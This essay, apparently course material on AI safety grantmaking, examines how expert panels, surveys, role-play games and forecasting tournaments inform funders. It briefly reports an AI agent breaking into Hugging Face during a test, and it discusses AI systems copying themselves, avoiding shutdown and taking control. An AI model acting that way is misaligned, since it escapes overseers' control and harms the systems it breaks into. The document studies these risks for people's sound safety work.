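In July 2026 a writer preparing a course on AI safety grantmaking argued that the usual application process requires an applicant to work out what the field is missing, design a project to supply it, and be the right person to run that project. Someone who can identify a gap well but doesn't want to manage staff never applies. The writer proposed that funders hire full-time "field strategists" to find the gaps and publish project plans, so that grantmakers would judge only who should carry them out. Earlier in the year, someone at Coefficient Giving had told the writer that the organisation had no real high-level strategy against which it assessed incoming applications.

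An employee of Coefficient Giving disagreed in the comments. In her experience, grantmakers there either had or were developing a theory of victory and a view of which projects it required. She added that people who set strategy for a whole field get poor feedback on it, and that making grants is a fairly good way to get some. She acknowledged that the two accounts may describe different teams or different months. Another commenter with grantmaking experience thought that a strategist should also make grants, because even a long strategy document leaves out much of what its author knows.

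By making grants, funders learn things that no survey would teach them, such as which projects nobody competent offers to run, what the work costs, and which grantees deliver. If a funder advertises for people to train government inspectors and receives no good application in a year, it has solid evidence about whether qualified people are available. Funders rarely learn whether the finished work reduced the danger, since well-run testing projects can produce reports that companies ignore.

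The applications are also a selected sample. People read a funder's website before they apply and describe their projects in terms they expect it to like, so a funder that believes in testing will receive many proposals for tests and may conclude that the field agrees with it. One commenter in the same exchange complained that people in AI safety read much the same blog posts and strategy documents, and that their bets are therefore likely to fail together. A funder would be slow to notice such a failure through grantmaking alone. The invented funder could learn more from its next grant if it wrote down beforehand what it expects companies to do with the results, and asked someone who doubts the plan to do the same.

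## What can policy experts say about whether a plan would work?

The invented funder's third assumption is that governments will step in when a company ignores a test result. Policy advisers are the natural people to ask, since they know how laws pass and how ministries use them. But "Would government action work?" combines three questions: whether a measure is desirable, which depends partly on values; whether it would be effective, meaning it would reduce the danger once in force; and whether anyone will adopt it. The answers can differ. An adviser might want a global treaty but expect no major power to sign it, or might expect every company to sign a pledge but think it would change nothing.

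Suppose a law requiring outside audits has a 10% chance of passing and would cut the chance that a company ignores a serious warning by 50 percentage points. A voluntary standard has an 80% chance of adoption but would cut the chance of an ignored warning by only five points. Multiplying the two numbers for each measure gives an expected cut of five points for the law and four for the standard. An adviser who looked only at the chance of adoption would dismiss the law, even though its expected cut is slightly larger.

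A funder also has to consider what its own money would change. If a grant could raise either measure's chance of adoption by five percentage points, spending it on the law would be worth 2.5 points and spending it on the standard only 0.25. So a panel's finding that a law is unlikely to pass is a poor reason to stop working for it, unless the panel also thinks the funder can't make it more likely to pass.

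### RAND's panel of 24 experts

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) reports an online Delphi study that Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar ran for RAND with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures for mitigating harms that included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control.

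The panel rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end it had become more sceptical that most of them were feasible. The highest-rated categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The lowest-rated were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years.

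Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to concentrate on the better-rated categories that do not need the federal government. They suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal *safe harbours*, which protect researchers from legal action when they probe AI models in good faith. This advice is useful to the invented funder even if the panel turns out to be bad at forecasting, because the funder's plan has no backup for when its tests miss a danger. Independent researchers who can look for flaws without fearing a lawsuit would partly fill that gap.

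#### Why did confidence in feasibility fall?

There are at least two possible explanations. One is that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, during the two months of the study, and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety the same day. Anyone who had rated federal measures before then had good reason to rate them lower afterwards.

The Delphi procedure could have had the same effect without any news. When rating mandatory audits alone, an expert may think of two obstacles, then learn about several more from other members in the next round. Naming an obstacle takes less time than explaining how to get around it, so written feedback may make every measure look harder than it is.

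How to use the study today depends on which explanation is right. If the change of president lowered the ratings, they could rise again with the next change in politics. A new Congress would affect them less if the panel discovered practical obstacles, such as a shortage of qualified auditors.

The categories are broad. "Mandatory audits" could mean an accountant checking once a year that a company has a safety policy, or engineers with full access to an unreleased model. The first would be easier to enact, but the second would be more likely to find a problem. An expert who gives the category a middling score for both desirability and feasibility may be averaging two very different laws.

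### What happened after the panel answered

Nearly two years later, some of the panel's expectations can be compared with events.

| The panel's view in early 2025 | The position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive federal measures are unlikely within five to ten years | Congress has passed none, though several bills are pending |
| Voluntary safety standards are among the most promising measures | The heads of six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord |
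| Mandatory audits are among the least promising | Illinois has passed a law that requires them |
| Government restrictions on actors are among the least promising | The federal government briefly forced one company to withdraw two models |

#### Congress

The forecast about the federal government has held so far. In June 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a draft law for the largest AI developers. It would require these companies to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act, which contains the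 safety rules, had not yet had a hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Few people would have predicted that in early 2025. Yet National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the president can still veto bills and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. It warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) notes that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

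#### Companies and states

The voluntary approach has also developed much as the panel expected. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The signatures support a forecast that companies would accept such measures, but it is still unknown how an auditor's warning would affect a profitable product.

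Illinois is harder to score. Based on the panel's results, RAND suggested that progress might depend on the states, and in July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits. This fits RAND's suggestion, but it also means that about 17 months after the last round, a state adopted one of the measures the panel had rated least promising. The experts may have been thinking of a federal mandate when they rated audits. They may also have thought audits were achievable but undesirable, or likely to be ineffective, and the fact that a law passed doesn't show that either view was wrong.

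State laws also depend on what Washington allows. A December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, though Broadband Breakfast reported in June that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts. The June draft would have frozen state laws on how developers build AI for three years. Federal rules would then have overridden Illinois's law and the safety laws of California and New York. National Law Review considers Congress far less likely to override the states since the election. Anyone who expects states to lead is therefore also forecasting what the federal government will do, even if the questionnaire treats the two as alternatives.

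#### The executive branch

The most surprising events came from the executive branch. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), his administration also imposed export controls that month that forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

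This was a restriction on a particular company that required no new law, not the comprehensive federal action that the panel thought unlikely. The episode is better evidence than any rating about the funder's assumption that governments will step in, because it shows that a government hostile to AI regulation could take a model away from the public within weeks, and that such an intervention can end just as quickly. A panel rating 11 categories of measures may never discuss a minister using an old power in a new way, so organisers should also ask which existing powers a government could use immediately.

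#### A bill that might miss its own example

Even if experts correctly forecast that a law will pass, the law may not work. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems.

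Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill as introduced might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Several of the AI researchers interviewed in 2025 expected companies to keep their most capable models internal. If they are right, this gap would matter more each year.

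Policy experts are well placed to find gaps in what a law covers, because this takes a careful reading of its definitions and some knowledge of how companies work. If an organiser asks them whether a draft law would have applied to a past incident, others can check their answer. Asking them to rate the effectiveness of "shutdown powers" from one to five is much less useful.

### How much credit does the panel deserve?

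The absence of a comprehensive federal law so far is only weak evidence that the experts were right about Congress, and little reason to trust them about the rest, because their forecast covers five to ten years and fewer than two have gone by. Suppose one panel had put the chance of such a law within ten years at 10%, and another had put it at 60%. If the yearly chance is constant, the first panel's estimate implies about a 98% chance of two years without a law, and the second's implies about 83%. Someone who began by trusting both panels equally should now favour the first by only 54 to 46.

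The forecast was also for little change. In early 2025 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI safety, companies were already publishing voluntary policies, and the new president opposed regulation. A newspaper reader could have predicted more of the same. To learn whether expertise improved the forecast, the organisers would need to ask a group of non-specialists the same questions, and to include events on which the two groups were likely to differ.

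The entries in the table also aren't independent tests. Three of the four depend partly on how the same administration treats AI companies, so an expert with a good sense of that could have done well on them while knowing little about AI. Ratings of desirability can't be checked against any outcome. One panel's record over two years is too short to show that its experts have skill, and Illinois's audit law is only one case, so it can't show that they lack it.

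### A European panel chosen for its disagreements

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) separated two of the three questions. They ran a Policy Delphi, the variant used to find opposing positions, on the future of AI regulation in the European Union. The study covered the risks of AI, gaps in European rules, citizen participation, global cooperation and industrial policy. They also wanted to know how a law could be *future-proof*, meaning that it would still work after the technology had changed. In the first round, participants rated eight statements about the future on two five-point scales, one for how probable each statement was and one for how desirable.

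In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and European institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so there were 29 participants in all. Only two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

#### The gap between wanting and expecting

Participants tended to want outcomes they did not expect. For example, 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. They also wanted new ways for citizens to take part in governing AI, but were much less confident of getting them. Conversely, 81% expected AI to outpace governments over the following ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, and 86% considered that undesirable.

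The researchers call this a "desirability-probability gap" and connect it to the speed of AI development and the power of AI companies, though they acknowledge that such gaps are not unique to AI. A more ordinary explanation would apply in any field. Governments have usually already adopted the measures that are both desirable and easy, so the desirable measures still under discussion are mostly hard ones. To show that AI is special, researchers would have to ask the same pair of questions about a field such as housing or pensions and find a smaller gap.

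The paired ratings are useful to a planner even if the gap between them is ordinary. If the researchers had asked only about desirability, a reader could have read the 86% for global governance as a sign of momentum.

#### Enforcement

The experts gave their clearest advice on what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as technology changes. The Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts extra obligations on general-purpose models. Lawmakers tried to make it last by defining AI in technology-neutral terms, and provided for *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies can try out products under supervision before they fully comply with the law. Among the experts, 84% thought it important for regulators to have enough resources to enforce the Act, while 61% thought the neutral definition was important and 50% thought the sandboxes were.

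The question of adoption has two parts: whether a parliament will pass a law and whether anyone will enforce it. One participant recalled that AI companies in the United Kingdom had promised early access for testing and had not given it. Four in five disagreed that European policy should continue to rely on industry regulating itself. The hypothetical funder should therefore ask its advisers whether a law will pass, and also how many inspectors the regulator has and what they are paid.

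In 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws. Ojanen and colleagues fear this could take away some of the tools regulators need. Whether or not they are right, the proposal supports the experts' view that a law's usefulness depends on political decisions made after it passes.

#### Why was there so little disagreement?

The researchers set out to map disagreement but found more consensus, or at least neutrality, than they had expected. This is partly because of how they measured consensus. They added up the shares for the two most popular neighbouring answers and called consensus "high" if the total exceeded 80%. On whether governments would severely restrict the development of larger models over safety concerns, 41% of the experts answered "unlikely" and another 41% chose the neutral middle. This counted as high consensus, but a policymaker who heard that experts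 agreed would probably not realise that two in five had taken no position.

The panel also had little opportunity to argue, so the exercise was closer to two linked surveys than to a debate. The researchers described the first round to participants only in general terms, let new people join for the second, and did not ask anyone to reconsider an answer. They did this because there was a lot of text to share and they wanted more perspectives.

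The written comments showed disagreements that were not visible in the numerical results. Participants rated AI's risks similarly, but some were thinking of harms to society over the next few years and others of threats to humanity's existence. Many comments praised citizen participation, but it came last when participants had to rank priorities. One participant explained that it was more important to first create institutions that could use what citizens say.

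The shortage of industry participants probably made the panel more favourable to regulation, as the researchers admit. They argue that this matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. That is true of companies that already comply, but a company that benefits from weak enforcement might be content with a clear law that nobody enforces.

#### Two panels on voluntary measures

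The European panel rejected reliance on self-regulation, while RAND's panel put voluntary standards among its two best options. MIT's summary of the study of 272 experts supports the European position, concluding that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. The panels may differ because of who sat on them or because Americans and Europeans have different governments, but they also answered different questions. Someone could consistently believe that voluntary standards are the most promising measure available in Washington and that nobody should rely on them alone. To find out whether the experts disagree, an organiser would have to ask both groups what a specific voluntary standard would change in a specific country.

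### "Should" and "will"

An older survey found broad agreement when it asked experts only whether measures were desirable. In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) sent 50 statements to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that all but one of the statements had majority support, and that average support was 85%. Almost everyone (98%) agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. Most also agreed that a company should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

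The results were useful at the time because regulators and standards bodies were starting to write rules, and they could start from a list of practices that few specialists opposed. The results also made it harder for a company to claim that outside audits were a fringe idea.

However, all 50 statements were about what "AGI labs", the survey's term for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, should do. Respondents could agree with every statement without choosing between practices or saying what they would give up for them, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Their support is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a limited budget or a deadline.

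The survey therefore cannot test the funder's second assumption, that companies will act on results. A researcher could strongly agree that their company should pause if it finds a dangerous capability, but believe there is a 10% chance that it would. The survey recorded only the first opinion. Employees of AI companies agreed with the statements more than academics did, but this is weak evidence that companies would follow the practices, because few of the employees could decide to delay a product. A company can also change its position, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

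The plural in "AGI labs should pause" may also lead respondents to imagine all the companies pausing together, which would leave none of them behind. In practice, one company usually finds the danger first and has to decide what to do while its competitors continue. A chief executive who sincerely supports a general pause could still refuse to pause alone.

Some of the least popular practices have turned out to matter a great deal. Treating internal use of a model much like a public release, including assessing its risks beforehand, ranked 45th out of 50 by average agreement, just above notifying a government before release. Both practices still had more support than opposition, but a funder who had funded work only on the ten most popular practices would have overlooked models that companies use internally without releasing them.

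Organisers can turn "should" into a forecast by returning to the funder's rewritten assumption and asking company staff how likely their employer is to hold back a model that exceeds the company's own danger threshold. Employees may refuse to answer or overstate the likelihood, so it would help to ask them the same question about a competitor. If staff at every company expect their own employer to wait and the others to go ahead, some of them are wrong.

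#### Effective and technically feasible

A 2024 survey went further by asking 76 specialists how effective 27 measures would be against four systemic risks from general-purpose AI. They judged many of the measures to be both effective and technically feasible, which helps answer a minister who claims that nothing can be done. But "technically feasible" means that engineers and auditors would know how to carry out a measure, and a measure can be feasible for years without any government or company adopting it. RAND's panel was more pessimistic, but this does not contradict the survey, because RAND's experts also considered whether politics would allow a measure.

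Judgements of effectiveness are also the hardest to check. Few of these measures had been in force long enough for anyone to observe their effects, so specialists had to reason from other industries or from how they expected companies to behave. Illinois's audits could eventually provide direct evidence if someone records what the auditors find and what companies change afterwards.

### What role-play exercises add

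Advisers can recommend a firm response in a questionnaire without having to carry it out, but in a role-play exercise they have to make the decision themselves. Each player takes the part of, say, a minister or chief executive, and the facilitator introduces events that force a choice before anyone has enough information. A player who recommended a pause may abandon it when another player announces a faster model.

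*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators learned from 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible futures for AI. Races between players made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These dynamics would be hard to learn about from a survey, because each player's choice depends on what the others have just done.

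The designers, however, choose the rules, including how fast AI improves, the consequences of a delay, whether players can inspect each other's laboratories, and when a crisis arrives. If the rules give a large advantage to whoever builds the most capable system first, players will race in session after session. Forty-three sessions under similar assumptions can show how people respond to those assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. Players also do not risk losing a real job or election, which may make them bolder than a real minister, and someone playing a chief executive may act out a caricature of one.

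Exercises are therefore more informative alongside other methods. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* examines what businesses and civil society can do when governments leave gaps. It draws on five role-play exercises, interviews, and a review of earlier research. If players in an exercise ignore an auditor's warning, an interviewer can ask people who have worked with auditors whether they have seen this happen.

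Organisers can also vary the rules deliberately. For the invented funder, they could run a scenario with ten groups of former company staff and officials, in which a tester tells the company that its new model is dangerous. Five groups learn that a competitor will release a similar model within a month, and the other five learn that the competitor has received the same warning. If the company players delay the release only in the second version, the funder has found a condition missing from its plan, and could try to meet it by having its testers examine competing models at the same time.

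## Does argument change experts' minds, and are they more accurate afterwards?

Most of the consultations described so far only recorded experts' views or let them revise those views after reading comments. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose account of a 2022 forecasting tournament won Open Philanthropy's $75,000 prize, has tested persuasion more directly. It has twice brought together people who disagree about the danger from AI, had them argue for weeks or months, and recorded their probabilities before and after. The arguments changed those probabilities very little. Some of the tournament's questions now have answers, so we can also compare the forecasters' accuracy.

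### A tournament built for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about whether humanity would survive to 2100.

The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, and then in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters. Finally, they read another team's summary of its reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a motive to explain anything useful they knew.

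That motive was weakest on the questions that mattered most, because nobody in 2022 could award a prize for accuracy about 2100. A few months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for long-run ones are hard to find.

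The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI. Summaries of the results put the median AI expert's probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster's at about 0.4%. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, people had hoped that bringing together the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions. The original report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), called this failure to persuade the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the tournament, since the participants had exchanged millions of words.

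#### Should they have converged?

The puzzle rests partly on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they have identical priors and each knows the others' final probabilities and knows that they are rational. A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. The paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice.

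Without that assumption, people can share all their evidence, reason correctly and still be far apart. Suppose one person starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe (odds of 1 to 3) and another with 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999). Both accept that a new finding is three times as likely to appear if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. Each therefore triples their odds, which moves the first person to 50% and the second to about 0.3%. The gap between them roughly doubles, even though they agree about what the finding means.

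By the same arithmetic, a sceptic at 0.12% could agree with someone at 20% only after seeing evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Sceptics will rarely find an argument in an online discussion that strong.

### Eight weeks of work between sceptics and worried experts

Critics of the tournament said that its participants had spent too little time on AI and that it included the wrong experts. The Forecasting Research Institute responded with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement and what would resolve it. The project ran in April and May 2023. The Institute published its report in March 2024, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises it.

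The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

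The main question was the probability that AI would cause existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
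| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within a five-year period before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap on the main question shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, nearly all because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Even this overstates the effect of argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 was released in March 2023.

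#### The search for cruxes

The Institute also asked the participants to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger question. It wanted cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030, and it ranked them by how much each group expected the answers to change its view.

To illustrate such a ranking, suppose the crux is whether, by 2030, an outside evaluator will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

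| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the evaluator finds such a system | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 30% | 3% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 17.5% | 0.5% |

The gap is now 24 points. It would grow to 27 if the evaluator found such a system, because the concerned person would become more worried. It would fall to 17 if the evaluator did not find one. An observer who puts the chance of a finding at 40%, halfway between the two people's estimates, expects a gap of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points. Resolving the crux is therefore expected to narrow the gap by an eighth.

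The best real crux that both groups shared was of this kind. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as autonomous replication and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

The Institute points out that a large disagreement is unlikely to have a single question that would resolve much of it, so this result need not be a failure. If such a question existed, the two sides would probably have found it and already disagree less. The concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Many popular topics of debate, including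 the economic effects of AI over the next few years and progress on most capabilities, were weak cruxes for both groups.

The answer to a question can also change one person's estimate a lot without narrowing the disagreement much. The Institute gives the example of a sceptic at 1% who sees a one-in-five chance that some event will happen, and who would move to 3.4% if it did and to 0.4% if it did not. Moving to 3.4% would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but close only 2.4 points of a 20-point gap.

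The most useful result for the hypothetical funder is that tests of dangerous capabilities would inform both groups. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years of testing found no dangerous capabilities. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began inside a test, would be a good occasion to ask the same 22 people whether their views have changed.

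#### What the two sides still disagreed about

The Institute found moderate evidence against the simplest explanation, that the participants had not listened. They had spent hours on the task, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the summaries had at least one gap. A commenter on the results noticed that the concerned group began its account of its own position by saying that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' summary left this out. Soares had made essentially the same point to Carlsmith, so the sceptics may have missed one of the arguments that mattered most to the other side.

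The last three rows of the earlier table show where the two groups disagreed more clearly than the headline figures do. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, and they gave fairly similar odds of something going very badly wrong within a thousand years. They differed over how quickly AI would become vastly more capable than people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

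The Institute found two starting points beneath these differences. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter thought their position could explain this, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can cite the historical record. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on AI risk debates from a popular podcast, also traces the disagreement to different causal premises.

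Another participant in the comments objected that the definition of catastrophe was too narrow. He thought it covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, since AI systems could take control of the world and leave a growing economy with millions of people in it. The Institute answered that it had checked its findings with the question about 60% of people dying, where the gap between the two groups was still very large. That check covers catastrophes that kill billions and leave survivors, but not takeovers with few deaths, so the groups' views on such takeovers remain largely unknown.

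#### Were the sceptics simply the wrong people to persuade?

Much of the public discussion was about whom the Institute had chosen. One commenter, himself a superforecaster, argued that supporters of a complicated argument should worry if it fails to persuade careful people with good track records who have spent dozens of hours on it. Others replied that the Institute had picked these people because they were sceptical. He agreed, but pointed out that the superforecasters in the original tournament were closer to a random sample and had not been persuaded either.

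Selection explains why the two groups started far apart, though it may not explain why they stayed there. One of the two experts among the sceptics made a similar point, saying that the group's estimates could have risen by a few points if closer study had revealed flaws in their early thinking. But the superforecasters had already taken part in the tournament, heard the case for concern, and kept their low estimates, so the Institute had in effect selected people whom these arguments had already failed to persuade. A fairer test would recruit people who had never studied the subject, randomly assign some of them to spend eight weeks with the strongest advocates of each side, and compare them with people who had read about something else.

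Small changes of view are also common in adversarial collaborations in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its own theory holds and when the other's does. Knowing when each theory holds is more useful to a planner than a half-hearted compromise on a number.

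### Who was right about the near future?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 2022 forecasts. On AI, both groups expected far less than happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
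|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For each of the four results, the experts gave what happened two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so someone who expected fast progress would have done well on every one. It is therefore safer to count them as little more than one success for the experts. That makes the experts' advantage closer to three to one than to the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the results were unrelated.

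By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and here the experts did worse. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million.

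Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The typical participant was less accurate than two rules that need no expertise: predict no change, or extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation. The questions favoured these rules, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, an organiser should calculate the trend forecast before reading a panel's answers.

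#### The monthly panel

The Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters roughly once a month for three years. Asking precise questions repeatedly can reveal errors sooner than a single tournament can.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 of how well the best AI system would do on a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when the Institute published the forecasts. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems. When the survey began, the leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts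 therefore underestimated the result by about three problems. That is too few to show much by itself, but the error is in the same direction as in the tournament.

A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and readers who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well. These leaders have products to sell, but excluding them from a panel on capabilities would have made its forecasts worse.

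In spring 2026 the panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that is better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If they do agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security had earlier given a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, but they used a different definition. The panel's past errors are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much.

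An early question asked panel members to predict how the panel would later describe the state of the world, but the Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as probabilities of those states. It corrected the text after readers complained in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that a later blog post called superforecasters "bullish" about AI overtaking them at forecasting, while the full report was more cautious. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but its advice to read beyond the summary is sound.

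#### Did accurate forecasters see more risk or less?

The Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A planner therefore can't use accuracy on those questions to decide which side's long-run estimates to trust.

Part of the explanation may be that 38 questions, many of them about slow trends, measure a person's skill only roughly, and this noise pushes any correlation towards zero. More questions will resolve in 2030, but they should not be expected to settle the matter, because the two sides in the adversarial collaboration hardly differed about whether AI would become powerful. A forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of AI systems.

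### Why a record on benchmarks carries over only partly

Benchmarks are unusually well suited to forecasting because past scores are public, a trend is usually visible, and the result is known within a few years and undisputed. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well has shown that they understand how fast AI systems improve. This is good evidence that they can also judge related questions, such as when AI systems will be able to do a week of a programmer's work, and therefore the funder's premise that there will be dangerous capabilities for its testers to find.

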